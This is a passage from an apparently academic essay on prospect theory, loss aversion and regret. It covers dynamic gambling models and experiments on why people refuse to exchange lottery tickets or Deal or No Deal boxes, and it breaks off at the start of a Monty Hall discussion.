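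Before the raffle, Anna compares a 10 percent chance of 40 euros with a 5 percent chance of 100 and plans to gamble. After winning, she takes the sure 40 euros over a 50 percent chance of 100. Her preference changes because halving a probability from 1 to 0.5 cuts its weight by 58 percent, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts it by only 29 percent. Someone who solved the problem backwards would replace the later choice with a sure 40 euros and miss the plan Anna prefers at the start.

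Without this shortcut, the direct method is to compare every possible plan, as Nicholas Barberis did in a model of a gambler who can make up to five bets. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, repeated his search on a desktop computer. The search took 39 seconds for five bets and 27 hours for seven, and they estimated 300 days for eight. They then found a faster method, which is to calculate the best distribution of final winnings and then work out which plan produces it.

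Because her preferences change along the way, what Anna actually does depends on how well she knows herself. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, define the three kinds of planner that most of this literature uses:

- A naive planner makes the best plan she can at every moment but carries out only its first step, because at the next moment she makes a new plan.
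- A precommitted planner makes the best plan at the start and has some way of binding herself to it.
- A sophisticated planner cannot bind herself but knows what she will do later. She starts from the last decision and works back, treating her later choices as fixed, and at each step values the whole lottery that those choices produce.

If Anna can have either the raffle ticket or a sure 8 euros, what she does depends on which kind of planner she is. The naive Anna takes the ticket, which seems as good as a sure 10 euros because she expects to gamble if she wins. But if she wins, she takes the 40 euros instead, so she actually chose a 10 percent chance of 40 euros, which she would have valued at just under 6 euros. The sophisticated Anna foresees that she wouldn't gamble, so she takes the 8 euros. The precommitted Anna takes the ticket and gambles if she wins.

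Experience could turn a naive planner into a sophisticated one. In Hu and Zhou's model, she repeatedly observes what she actually does and plans around it. In a problem with T periods, she needs at most T − 1 rounds. In their calculations, she needs more rounds when probability weighting is stronger.

A moving reference point can cause the same problem even without probability weighting. In the example of the two sealed boxes, the host could offer Anna 1 euro to swap and then 1 euro to swap back. Accepting both offers would give her a sure 2 euros, so the naive Anna accepts the first. If the new box then becomes her reference point, she refuses the second, since 1 euro is far below the 46.5 she needs. She is left with the other box and 1 euro, a result she would have valued at −33.8 when she started.

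The sophisticated Anna knows she will refuse the second offer, so she refuses the first as well. With ten offers, she would refuse the tenth whichever box she held, so the ninth is in effect a single offer, which she would also refuse, and so on back to the first. Someone whose reference point stays at her first box can accept all ten offers and finish with that box and 10 euros. So if the reference point moves quickly, foresight makes a person more reluctant to give up what she has.

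### Whether later offers weaken the refusal

Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* know that the show's "bank" will keep offering them either money for their box or another swap. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna argue that cumulative prospect theory still predicts that contestants will refuse to swap. They solve the expected-utility version by backward induction and again find that contestants are indifferent to swapping. They cannot do this for cumulative prospect theory, so they combine everything that may happen later into a single lottery over final sums of money. They reason that if the prizes are in random boxes and the contestant expects later offers to depend only on which prizes remain, a swap is as likely to raise her final sum by any given amount as to lower it by that amount. Loss aversion then makes the swap unattractive, as in the one-step case.

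The condition on later offers is reasonable. They cite several studies, including their own, in which the bank's money offers depended on the remaining prizes, mainly on their average. In the Italian show, the bank knows what is in the contestant's box, so its offers could reveal something about the contents, but the rules required its first offer to be a swap whatever the box held.

The calculation itself is less sound, because it measures what a contestant ends up with after a swap against the contents of her old box, but values keeping that box at zero. Suppose the host will later offer Anna 45 euros for whichever box she holds, and she knows she will accept. She ends up with 45 euros whether or not she swaps. But the calculation gives swapping a value of −22.7, because 45 euros is either 55 less or 45 more than her old box contains.

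Comparing what each box would eventually bring Anna fixes this problem. The symmetry that Blavatskyy and Pogrebna need then holds, provided that the contestant's later decisions also depend only on the remaining prizes. But Anna's reason to refuse a swap becomes weaker, because swapping makes no difference if she later sells her box. If an unrelated coin toss decides whether she will sell, swapping is worth −21.3, the same as for the two separate lotteries. If the chance that she will sell is 90 percent, swapping is worth −6.9, and if she is certain to sell, she has no reason to refuse. Contestants who expect to take the bank's money should therefore care less about which box they hold.

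### Keeping a lottery and declining a gamble

The status quo means different things in the bank's two kinds of offer. When the bank offers a swap, the status quo is to keep the box and the risk that comes with it. In a casino, the status quo is usually to keep one's money and decline further risk. Loss aversion favors the status quo in both cases because the alternative brings possible losses relative to the box or the money. But people who can stop at any time may be willing to start a series of bets even though they would refuse any one of them alone.

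*A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) showed how this follows from cumulative prospect theory. The gambler in the model measures gains and losses from the money he had when he entered the casino, which offers only even chances of winning or losing a fixed stake. Suppose the stake is 10 euros, there are at most five bets, and the gambler plans to leave as soon as he loses one.

| What happens | Probability | Final result |
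|---|---|---|
| Loses the first bet | 1/2 | −10 |
| Wins one, then loses | 1/4 | 0 |
| Wins two, then loses | 1/8 | +10 |
| Wins three, then loses | 1/16 | +20 |
| Wins four, then loses | 1/32 | +30 |
| Wins all five | 1/32 | +50 |

The plan is fair, but it is positively skewed because it limits the loss to 10 euros and leaves a small chance of winning 50. Winning all five bets has a weight of 0.103, more than three times its probability. With the standard weighting functions, a gambler finds the plan attractive if his λ is below about 1.62, but accepts a single bet only if his λ is below 0.93. Many published estimates of λ lie between those two numbers.

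A naive gambler will not follow his plan. Suppose his λ is 1.6 and he planned to make a fifth bet if he won the first four. Once he has won them, the chance of winning the fifth is one half, which he underweights. He stops, because he prefers a sure gain of 40 euros (worth 25.7 to him) to an even chance of 50 or 30 (worth 24.7). He also planned to leave if he lost the first bet. But a sure loss of 10 euros is worth −12.1 to him, while one more bet, which would leave him either even or 20 euros down, is worth −10.1, so he keeps playing. Economists call his plan loss-exit and his behavior gain-exit.

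Barberis found this reversal for a wide range of parameter values. A sophisticated gambler who cannot commit to a plan foresees the reversal and almost always stays out. If he can commit, for instance by leaving his bank card at home, he may go in and keep to the plan. Hu and colleagues extended the calculation to 20 bets and found that a naive gambler who enters will stop when he is ahead but never when he is behind.

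The difference between how winners and losers choose depends on a reference point that adjusts slowly as wealth changes. If the gambler reset his reference point to his current wealth after every bet, a man who had just won and a man who had just lost would face the same problem and make the same choice, provided they had the same number of bets left.

### The theorem that a naive gambler never stops

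In a richer market, a naive gambler may keep going even after he wins. Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* that a naive person with cumulative prospect theory preferences gambles forever if four conditions hold.

1. The value function is continuous and strictly increasing, with finite slopes on the left and right of every wealth level. The ratio of the left slope to the right slope never exceeds some finite number. Ebert and Strack call the smallest such number λ, and for a typical value function with its kink at the reference point it measures loss aversion.
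2. There is at least one probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which w+(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w−(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp).
3. The person is naive and uses definite rules for stopping, without tossing coins. The rules must also be uniformly integrable, a technical condition that excludes schemes such as doubling the stake without limit.
4. Wealth moves along a continuous random path with no deadline, and the person can stop at any point. The path is a Markov diffusion, which means that its drift and volatility depend only on its current level. Both must change smoothly enough (they must be Lipschitz continuous), and the volatility must always be positive.

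The second condition requires probability weighting to be strong enough to overcome loss aversion. With λ = 2.25 and p = 0.05, the right-hand sides of the two inequalities are 0.106 and 0.894. The standard weighting functions give 0.132 and 0.850, so both inequalities hold. Ebert and Strack report that p can be as high as 0.072, so the gambles need not be extreme long shots.

The proof begins with a single small gamble in which the person plans to stop if she loses 1 cent or gains 19. On a fair path, she has a 5 percent chance of reaching the gain first. Over such small distances the value function is nearly straight on each side of her reference point, so the gain counts for 0.132 × 19 = 2.5 and the loss for 2.25 × 0.850 = 1.9. She therefore prefers this plan to stopping now. Ebert and Strack describe her reasoning as "If I lose just a little bit more, I will stop." When she does lose a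 little more, another plan of the same kind looks just as good, so she continues. The argument also holds when she is well ahead or behind.

A naive gambler plays until she is bankrupt even when the game loses money on average. Ebert and Strack show this by rescaling an unfavorable path into a fair one and adjusting the value function to match, which leaves λ unchanged. Similarly, a naive investor never exercises an option that would pay her a profit today.

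The standard value function does not meet the first condition, because x^0.88 becomes infinitely steep at zero. It stays curved near the reference point however small the stakes, and the 5 percent gamble is slightly unattractive. An attractive gamble requires a rarer gain, with a probability just below 4 percent, where the weighting formula is less reliable. Ebert and Strack treat this case separately and get similar results.

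They also note that the result fails when a gambler can make only a few large, even bets, because she runs out of ways to build a skewed lottery and eventually stops. A deadline alone is not enough to stop her. With the standard estimates, a naive gambler who can bet on single numbers in French roulette will keep betting for as long as the casino allows, because each bet is skewed enough by itself.

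*Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that, even in Ebert and Strack's setting, a naive gambler may also quit voluntarily if she can let chance decide whether she stops, for example by tossing a coin.

A sophisticated person, who foresees their own later choices, goes to the opposite extreme if they cannot commit to a plan. Strack and Ebert, in *Never, Ever Getting Started*, show that under most versions of the theory, such a person never gambles or invests in stocks, however high the expected gain. Only a person who can commit behaves moderately. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, find that a precommitted gambler may enter a casino when the odds are against him, but stays out if they are bad enough.

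Ebert and Strack are surely right that never stopping is an unrealistic prediction. But their theorem does not contradict the prediction that Anna will refuse to swap her box. She refuses only because her reference point is a lottery, whereas the theorem assumes that the reference point is a fixed sum of money at each decision, though that sum can be any amount and can change over time.

### What people do after gains and losses

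People's willingness to take risks changes after they win or lose, though not always in the direction the theory predicts. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked people whether they would gamble after a gain or a loss. A prior gain made people more willing to gamble, which Thaler and Johnson called the house money effect. A prior loss generally made people more cautious, unless the gamble offered a chance to win back the full loss.

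In *Deal or No Deal?*, Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem and colleagues (2008) similarly found that contestants were more willing to reject the bank's money offers and play on after their earlier box openings had gone either very badly or very well. Because these contestants were turning down a sure sum, the result concerns their willingness to keep taking risks, not their attachment to a particular box.

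Cumulative prospect theory explains the choices of people who are behind better than those of people who are ahead. If a person who is behind still measures outcomes from where she started, diminishing sensitivity encourages her to gamble for a chance to get even. But the theory gives a person who is ahead no reason to become bolder. If she measures from where she started, she should be cautious, and if she has already accepted her winnings as normal, she should be as loss-averse as before.

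Alex Imas (2016) proposed in *The Realization Effect* that the response to a loss depends on whether it has been settled. In his experiments, people took more risk after a paper loss and less after they had handed over the money. One would expect this if paying a loss moves the reference point.

The most direct evidence on plans comes from Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*. They recruited 940 people online and offered them an even chance of winning or losing 10 cents. Some could make this bet once. Others started with $2.60 and could repeat it up to 26 times, stopping whenever they liked. Some of the second group first had to name the gain and the loss at which they wanted to stop. Of these, some were bound by their limits, while others only got a reminder when they reached one.

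Of the people who set limits and then started to bet, 80.8 percent made loss-exit plans, meaning that their loss limit was closer to their starting money than their gain limit was, and 7 percent did the reverse. The average gain limit was 3.81 times the average loss limit. But people who bet without a plan were three times as likely to quit after winning the first round as after losing it. Chance alone determined who won that round, so differences between the winners and the losers cannot explain this. Of the 57 people who reached a non-binding limit, usually the loss limit, 80.7 percent kept betting.

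More people started betting when they could bet repeatedly than when they could bet only once. In a smaller follow-up with 122 people, 67.5 percent accepted the single bet and 94.9 percent accepted the series with binding limits. Telling participants that no plan could change the average result made no difference to how many entered, so they do not seem to have thought that a plan would make them money.

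Heimer and colleagues found the same reversal in the records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage that required everyone to set a gain limit and a loss limit for each position. Of these traders, 46 percent usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, while 32 percent usually set the gain limit closer. Once a position was losing money, the traders' most frequent response was to move the loss limit further away. When it was making money, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Some may have believed that a falling price would recover, but that explanation is harder to apply to the experiment, where people knew that every bet was fair. The pattern remains in the version published in 2025.

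These results fit Barberis's naive gambler well. They do not fit the never-stopping theorem, since people often quit after a win, and they conflict with Thaler and Johnson's account of what winners do. They also do not suggest that people are fully sophisticated, because sophisticated gamblers without binding limits should mostly have stayed out. Still, more people entered when they could commit to a plan, so some apparently expected to break their plans otherwise. They were too optimistic about non-binding limits, which attracted about as many people as binding ones but did little to restrain them.

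Heimer and colleagues also considered whether people had failed to foresee that their reference point would move, and concluded that this did not match the data. The losers behaved as if they were still measuring gains and losses from the money they had started with. If people are equally slow to adopt a lottery as a reference point, Anna would still be measuring from her earlier wealth when the host made his first offer, and she would have no reason to refuse. But receiving a box may be more like handing over money than like watching a balance fall. If so, the box could become her reference point at once.

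## Tests with identical lottery tickets and sealed boxes

When experimenters give people a lottery ticket and offer to replace it with an equivalent one plus a small bonus, about half refuse. Expected utility theory predicts that everyone will accept. If people treat the ticket they hold as the reference point, cumulative prospect theory with the standard parameters predicts that nobody will. Researchers still disagree about why people refuse.

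### Lottery tickets and pens

Ellen Langer started this line of research in 1975. She sold one-dollar lottery tickets to 53 office workers, let half of them choose their ticket, and later asked what they would sell it for. Those who had chosen wanted over 8 dollars on average, and the others wanted 2. Langer thought that choosing a ticket gave people an illusion of control over the draw. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that her tickets carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have asked for more because they liked the ones they picked. They may also have expected to feel more regret if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it won.

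Bar-Hillel and Neter handed out tickets without letting anyone choose, and offered another ticket plus a bonus in exchange, instead of money alone. They ran seven experiments with students at the end of classes at Israeli universities. In most of them, a ticket had an expected value of about 2 shekels, with one shekel worth about a third of a dollar.

| Experiment | What students could exchange | Bonus | Students | Exchanged |
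|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket | Chocolate truffle | 61 | 41% |
| 2 | Ticket | 0.5 shekel | 94 | 38% |
| 3 | Ticket | 1 shekel | 160 | 49% |
| 4 | Ticket | Prize 50 percent larger | 106 | 55% |
| 5 | Ticket, with or without the owner's name | 1 shekel or a larger prize | 166 | 54% |
| 6 | Pen for an identical pen | 1 shekel | 173 | 91% |
| 7 | Ticket for one with a different number | 1 shekel | 32 | 53% |
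| 7 | Ticket for one with the same number | 1 shekel | 29 | 97% |

If we leave out the same-number tickets, about 49 percent of 619 students exchanged.

In the first experiment, 49 of the 61 students said that all tickets were equally likely to win. Of the 36 students who refused to exchange their ticket, 27 held this view, five thought their own ticket was more likely to win, and four thought it was less likely. Nine students said they exchanged because all the tickets were the same, and nine others gave the same reason for refusing.

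Attachment to a personalized ticket does not explain the refusals either. In a law class of 120, half of the students wrote their names on their tickets, and the two halves exchanged at almost the same rate (55 and 57 percent). The wording of the offer also did not matter in the fourth experiment, where one class heard about an exchange that came with a larger prize and another heard about a chance to play for a larger prize, which required an exchange.

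The results with pens rule out several further explanations. One shekel was evidently worth the trouble, because nearly everyone exchanged their pen to get it, even though those who exchanged had to wait and those who kept their pens could leave at once. The situation was as odd with pens as with tickets, and some students asked what the catch was. The psychologist Gretchen Chapman got a similar result in 1998 with a five-cent bonus. Up to 79 percent of people exchanged an object for an identical one, compared with about 45 percent when the two objects differed.

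The comparison with pens does not fully rule out suspicion. A student who suspects a trick has nothing to fear from an identical pen, but she could reasonably worry that the experimenter knows which ticket will win. In the first experiment he did know, because he had looked at the winning number before making the offer. In the seventh experiment, a student volunteer threw a die to determine the winner after the exchanges, so nobody could have known the result. Still, only 53 percent of students took a ticket with a different number. When students could copy their old number onto the new ticket, 28 of 29 exchanged. The exact rates are imprecise because there were so few students (the two different-number classes exchanged at 40 and 75 percent), but the gap between different and same numbers is large.

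People therefore hesitate when the old ticket could win and the new one could lose, as expected if they compare the tickets state by state.

### The bonuses were small by the theory's standards

With Anna's boxes, a person with the standard parameters would want a bonus of nearly half the prize to switch. The same person would want a smaller share of the prize to exchange a raffle ticket, because the chance of giving up the winner is small, but this would still be more than these students got. With 40 tickets and a prize of 80 shekels, about the size of the lotteries in the third experiment, the person would want 4.3 shekels to exchange a ticket worth 2 shekels on average.

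| Experiment | Offered | Needed with the standard parameters | A person accepts if λ is below | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 shekel | 4.1 to 4.7 shekels | 1.3 to 1.4 | 38% |
| 3 | 1 shekel | About 4.3 shekels | 1.5 | 49% |
| 4 | Prize 1.5 times as large | 1.8 to 1.9 times as large | 1.8 to 1.9 | 55% |

The fourth column makes the results look better for the theory. If students differ in how loss-averse they are, those with a low λ should accept and those with a high λ should refuse. The acceptance rates in the table are what we would expect if the median λ were between 1.5 and 1.8, which is close to the medians other researchers have found. This is only mild support, because almost any theory predicts that a better offer will attract more people, and the calculation uses the weighting function at probabilities of 2 to 5 percent, where it is not very reliable. Still, if people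 differ in loss aversion, an acceptance rate of one half is not evidence against the theory.

### Why regret theory predicts indifference

Bar-Hillel and Neter attribute the refusals to anticipated regret. A student who exchanges her ticket and loses may think she would have won if she had kept it. One refuser wrote that she would be angry if she exchanged her ticket and lost, but that if she kept it and lost, she could not know that exchanging would have helped. Regret theory gives people no reason to refuse, although it sounds like the natural way to formalize this explanation.

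In the version by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden that Blavatskyy and Pogrebna use, a person compares what she gets in each state with what the other option would have given her. She exchanges the held lottery h for the offered lottery f if

Σₛ p(s) × ψ(f(s), h(s)) > 0

where p(s) is the probability of state s, and ψ(x, y) measures how good it is to get x when she could have had y. The theory requires that ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so getting 0 and missing 100 is exactly as bad as getting 100 and missing 0 is good. For Anna's two boxes the sum is

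½ × ψ(100, 0) + ½ × ψ(0, 100) = 0

With more boxes, every pair of prizes appears twice with opposite signs, so the total is still zero. With a bonus of 1 euro, the sum becomes ½ × [ψ(101, 0) − ψ(100, 1)]. This is positive, because getting more and missing less are both improvements. Under formal regret theory, as under expected utility theory, Anna must therefore take the bonus. Half of Bar-Hillel and Neter's students did not take it.

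What the theory lacks is a difference between acting and doing nothing. Kahneman and Tversky had asked people in 1982 about two investors who each lost 1,200 dollars, one by switching to the wrong stock and the other by failing to switch to the right one. Almost everyone thought that the investor who had switched would feel more regret. Suppose, then, that regret over an exchange counts k times as much as regret over keeping. The value of Anna's plain swap becomes

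½ × (1 − k) × ψ(100, 0)

which is negative whenever k is above 1. This has the same form as the value of the swap under loss aversion with untransformed probabilities, with k in place of λ. The two explanations therefore make the same prediction about every plain swap, and no bonus, however finely an experimenter adjusts it, can tell them apart. Bar-Hillel and Neter in fact combine them, since they trace the regret to loss aversion. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change how people expect to feel without changing what they could win or lose.

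### Does it matter what people will find out?

In their second and third experiments, Bar-Hillel and Neter varied what people would learn about the ticket they gave up. They told some classes that they would announce the winning ticket's number and the names of its present and previous owners, so everyone would know who had given it away. They told other classes that they would announce the number and the present owner's name, or only the present owner's name. In one class, they withdrew the exchanged tickets from the lottery, so a ticket that someone had given up could not win.

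If people fear finding out that they gave up the winner, students should have been most reluctant to exchange when the announcement would name both owners. But over the two experiments, 63 percent exchanged in that arrangement, compared with 33 percent when they would hear the number, 44 percent when they would hear only the name, and 43 percent when exchanged tickets could not win. Students' answers to a direct question about regret also did not predict who exchanged.

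Loss aversion explains this result better. It predicts no trend, because the possible losses were the same whatever people would learn, and there was none. Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded instead that people can regret an exchange without finding out whether the old ticket won, merely because it might have won. That is possible, but it makes regret much harder to distinguish from loss aversion. They proposed a stricter test, in which the experimenter draws a value only for the ticket a person ends up with. The other ticket would never be assigned a value, but they still predicted that people would be reluctant to exchange.

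Later experiments gave stronger evidence for regret. In the first experiment in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets* (van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2011), more people exchanged a ticket if they had received it in a sealed envelope, which kept them from anticipating regret. In the second, more people exchanged when they had more reason to regret not exchanging. In both, differences in anticipated regret statistically accounted for the effect on people's choices. Loss aversion with the ticket as the reference point predicts neither result, because an envelope does not change the prizes or the odds.

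Maimaran (2011), in *To trade or not to trade*, also used envelopes, but for a different purpose. She gave 133 Israeli students green or yellow tickets, and the toss of a two-colored coin decided which color would pay 15 shekels. Anyone could exchange their ticket for one of the other color and receive 2 shekels for doing so. Of the students who could see their ticket's color, 63 percent exchanged it, compared with 80 percent of those whose ticket was in an envelope.

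Because exactly one color won, a student who had exchanged her ticket and lost knew that her old one would have won, even if the envelope had kept her from seeing it. Maimaran's explanation is that people can picture a ticket winning more easily when they can see it, because it is more vivid. In a separate experiment with 76 students, those who saw their ticket's color listed more thoughts about winning (3.1 on average, compared with 2.4). Vividness may also explain why Bar-Hillel and Neter's announcements had so little effect, since their students could all see their tickets.

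The difference of 17 points is not large by the standards of this research. Exchange rates in Bar-Hillel and Neter's classes ranged from 27 to 74 percent for no clear reason, and Maimaran's students came from only four classrooms. Her online follow-up with 67 people found a difference in the same direction but is weak evidence by itself. She assigned each person a number in a draw for a 50-dollar gift certificate and asked whether they would hypothetically exchange their number for another one plus 5 dollars. Of those who knew their number, 73 percent said yes, compared with 90 percent of those who did not know it. This difference is not significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08).

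People who knew their number also expected to feel more regret if they exchanged it and it won. Their average rating was 5.7 out of 7, against 4.7 for those who didn't. They did not expect more regret over keeping a losing number. Maimaran concludes that anticipated regret fully explains the effect of vividness. But people rated their regret after choosing, so some may have reported strong regret to justify refusing the exchange.

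Loss aversion can't explain why an envelope makes a difference, but it could explain part of the refusal rate. Under the standard parameters, the bonus in Maimaran's coin-toss lottery would have to be 7 shekels, and 2 shekels is enough only for people with a λ below about 1.17. If 63 percent of her students had a λ that low, they were less loss-averse than Bar-Hillel and Neter's students appear to have been.

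### Letting someone else make the exchange

Regret could also depend on who is responsible for the decision. Arlen and Tontrup (2015), in *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?*, argue that people refuse to trade because they expect to blame themselves if the trade goes wrong, and that most will trade if they can share the responsibility.

Arlen and Tontrup had participants in Jena, Germany, draw a ticket marked heads or tails that paid 8 euros if it matched a coin toss. Participants could exchange their ticket for the opposite one and 25 cents, but 70 percent kept it. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because everyone had to answer questions about the rules correctly before going on.

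Loss aversion predicts this result. With the standard parameters, a person would want about 3.70 euros to swap, and only people with a λ below 0.98 should swap for 25 cents. Thirty percent traded, which is close to the share of gain-seeking people that Campos-Mercade and colleagues found in their student sample.

But participants behaved differently when an agent made the first decision. The agent earned 2 euros for trading a participant's ticket, whether or not the participant then vetoed the trade. The vast majority let the trade stand, although most should have vetoed it if they preferred the ticket they held. In another version, participants could decide for themselves or stay ten minutes longer and let an agent decide. Half chose the agent, although they expected the agent to trade, and nearly all of them accepted the trade. Participants who only learned that someone else's agent had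 traded were as reluctant to trade as those without an agent, so a belief that the agent was well informed does not explain why people accepted the trades.

Anticipated regret explains these results well, and loss aversion can explain some of them if the reference point moves. Once an agent has decided to trade, a participant who does nothing ends up with the new ticket, so the new ticket becomes the status quo. A person who measures gains and losses from whatever she will have by default should then let the trade stand. A moving reference point does not explain why half of the participants gave up ten minutes to bring in an agent, unless they already wanted to trade and were looking for a way to do so without blame.

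### Does owning the ticket matter?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether ownership itself makes people reluctant to exchange a ticket, because every participant owned one. Kogler, Kühberger and Gilhofer (2013), in *Real and hypothetical endowment effects when exchanging lottery tickets*, compared people who owned a numbered ticket with people who had only inspected one. Both groups then chose between playing with that ticket and exchanging it for another. Everyone had looked at a ticket, and exchanging took the same effort in both groups, so neither familiarity nor effort can explain a difference between them.

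When the lottery was real, people valued a ticket they owned significantly more than one they had only inspected. Loss aversion predicts this, because only an owner can lose the ticket. Formal regret theory does not, because both groups faced the same possible outcomes. Regret over one's own actions could also explain the result, if giving up a ticket feels like more of an action than declining one you never owned. The comparison shows that ownership matters, but it doesn't distinguish loss aversion from this kind of regret.

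Kogler and colleagues nevertheless favor regret over loss aversion for lottery tickets. They also found that people who only imagined the situation predicted the difference correctly, both for themselves and for others. When they repeated the procedure with mugs, the results were ambiguous. Loss aversion should apply to mugs as well as tickets, whereas regret over an unlucky draw cannot arise with a mug. The ambiguous mug results are therefore only weak evidence for regret.

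### Does an exchanged ticket seem likelier to win?

In 2007, Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich proposed that people are reluctant to swap lottery tickets because they imagine the pain of giving up the winning one, and imagining this makes it seem more likely. Their explanation does not directly involve loss aversion or regret. According to Improbable Research's *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (2010), their four studies with 301 participants again found that people were reluctant to swap. Futility Closet's *Imagining the Worst* (2021) gives other examples of the same tendency, such as students who think a teacher is more likely to call on them when they have not done the reading.

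Loss aversion and regret theory both take probabilities as given, so neither predicts that a ticket's chances will seem to change when its owner gives it up. The proposal fits Maimaran's finding that people think more about winning when they can see their ticket.

It seems to conflict with Bar-Hillel and Neter's third experiment, in which 87 percent of the students agreed that an exchange could not affect their chances. Risen and Gilovich answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether people really believe it. People may know that all tickets have the same chance of winning and still act on a feeling that they don't.

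In Arlen and Tontrup's coin toss, someone who goes by expected value would turn down the 25-cent bonus if she felt that her ticket had more than a 51.6 percent chance of winning. She could easily have such a slight hunch without admitting it. In Bar-Hillel and Neter's third experiment, she would have to feel that the ticket she gave up had a 3.75 percent chance of winning, one and a half times the actual 2.5 percent. Distorted beliefs therefore explain refusals in coin tosses with tiny bonuses better than they explain refusals in raffles.

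### Swap offers on *Deal or No Deal*

All these experiments used small prizes. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna studied the French, Italian and British versions of *Deal or No Deal*, where the sealed boxes contained up to half a million euros. Between the bank's offers, the contestant opens the other boxes one by one. If she accepts a swap, she picks her new box herself from those still closed.

| | France | Italy | Britain |
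|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 49 | 100 | 355 |
| Boxes at the start | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Top prize | €500,000 | €500,000 | £250,000 |
| Contestants who received a swap offer | 41 | 100 | 63 |
| Accepted the first swap offer | 19 (46%) | 40 (40%) | 27 (43%) |
| Accepted at least one swap offer | 30 (73%) | 47 (47%) | 27 (43%) |

The French bank could offer swaps at any time, and some contestants received as many as four. The Italian bank had to make a first swap offer, which usually came after the contestant had opened six boxes. British contestants seldom received a swap offer. Those who did usually got one because they had rejected the last money offer and only two boxes were left.

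That last situation is the same as Anna's, but with much more money in the boxes. The theory should work best here, because no later money offer can make the choice of box irrelevant. With two boxes, anyone who has a λ above 0.93 and measures gains and losses from the contents of her box should refuse. Yet 43 percent of the British contestants accepted their first offer.

Blavatskyy and Pogrebna tested the contestants who received only one offer, country by country, and found no significant difference from an even split. Pooling the first offers gives a more powerful test. Contestants accepted 86 of 204, or 42 percent. If each had tossed a coin, a result at least this far from half would occur about 3 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 49 percent, so contestants leaned slightly toward keeping their boxes.

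If some contestants always prefer to keep their box and the rest are indifferent and swap half the time, then the keepers make up about 16 percent of contestants, with a plausible range of 2 to 29 percent. Under cumulative prospect theory with the standard parameters, all contestants would prefer to keep their box.

The French figure of 73 percent, which Blavatskyy and Pogrebna emphasize, is weaker evidence than it seems because a contestant with three or four offers has more chances to accept one. If the 41 French contestants had tossed a coin at each offer, about 30 would have accepted at least once, and 30 did. By the same calculation, 57 Italians would have accepted at least once, but 47 did.

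### One swap and then no more

Contestants who received a second offer did not answer consistently. This counts against explaining the pooled rate of 42 percent as a mix of loss-averse contestants, who should refuse, and gain-seeking contestants, who should accept, because each contestant should then give much the same answer every time.

| Answers to the first two offers | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
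| Accepted both | 1 | 3 |
| Accepted, then refused | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, then accepted | 11 | 7 |
| Refused both | 3 | 10 |

In France, 23 of 27 contestants changed their answer. Coin tosses would produce a split this uneven only about once in 3,000 times, so these contestants were neither following a fixed preference nor choosing at random. The Italian contestants changed their answer in 15 of 28 cases, close to the half expected from coin tosses.

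Most contestants who had swapped once refused to swap again. Across the two countries, only 4 of the 24 who had accepted the first offer accepted the second, compared with 18 of the 31 who had refused the first. Third offers followed the same pattern. Of the 19 French contestants who received three offers, 12 swapped once in total, five swapped twice, two never swapped, and none accepted all three. In Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's statistical analysis, an earlier swap reduced the odds that a French contestant would accept a new offer by about 80 percent. The size of the remaining prizes had no detectable effect. The contestant's age, sex and marital status also had none, except that women and older contestants in Italy were slightly more likely to refuse.

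If the reference point moves quickly, the new box becomes the one people are afraid to lose, which explains why they stop after one swap but not why they made the first. A slow-moving reference point also fits poorly, because contestants should then have been keen to return to their first box if it was still closed.

The way contestants got their boxes may be a better explanation. They received the first box at random but picked the second one themselves. In Langer's experiment, people wanted four times as much for a ticket they had chosen as for one they had been given. Klusowski and colleagues' point about regret also applies, because a contestant who gives up a box she picked has more to blame herself for. This would explain why some contestants swapped and then kept their new box, but not why so many of those who refused the first offer accepted the second. Some may have felt that they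 ought to use the option once, or read something into the bank's repeating the offer.

### How far the television data can be trusted

Hidden information is least likely to explain the responses to the first Italian offers, because the bank had to make them. Contestants accepted 40 out of 100 of these offers, which is on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Elsewhere the bank decided when to offer a swap, so a contestant could reasonably wonder why it had offered one. The second Italian offers were almost equally common when the contestant's prize was above the median of the remaining prizes as when it was below, but contestants may not have known that.

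The contestants had volunteered to gamble on television, so they may be less cautious than other people. British contestants could take advice from the host and other players, but French and Italian contestants could not. Much of the British data comes from fans who recorded the results on websites.

It is also unclear whether contestants treated the unknown prize as their own. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna see a hint of ownership in how Italian contestants behaved after swapping boxes. About 90 percent of them did not open their old box immediately, and those who had accepted the first offer opened an average of 5.6 other boxes before it. But they may have been putting off bad news, as someone who fears regret would.

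The show should be an ideal setting for regret. A contestant who plays to the end learns what was in the box she gave up, in front of a television audience, and the amounts can be life-changing. If anticipated regret were as strong there as in the experiments with visible tickets, very few contestants would have swapped without being paid to. More than 40 percent did, which is a problem for regret as well as for loss aversion, although a sealed box, like a sealed envelope, may make it harder to imagine what one is giving up.

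The refusals, on the other hand, do not count against expected utility theory, because the bank never added a bonus to its swap offers.

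## Tests in which switching is the better choice

In the Monty Hall problem, switching doubles a person's chance of winning, yet most people stay. This looks like strong evidence for an attachment to the status quo. Whether it also supports cumulative prospect theory depends on what people believe about their chances, and most wrongly believe that staying and switching are equally likely to win.

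### Why switching wins two times out of three

Suppose a host hides 100 euros behind one of three doors, with equal chances for each, and Anna picks door 1. He then opens an empty door, either 2 or 3, and lets her switch to the other closed door. He must do this wherever the money is, and if doors 2 and 3 are both empty, he opens one of them at random.

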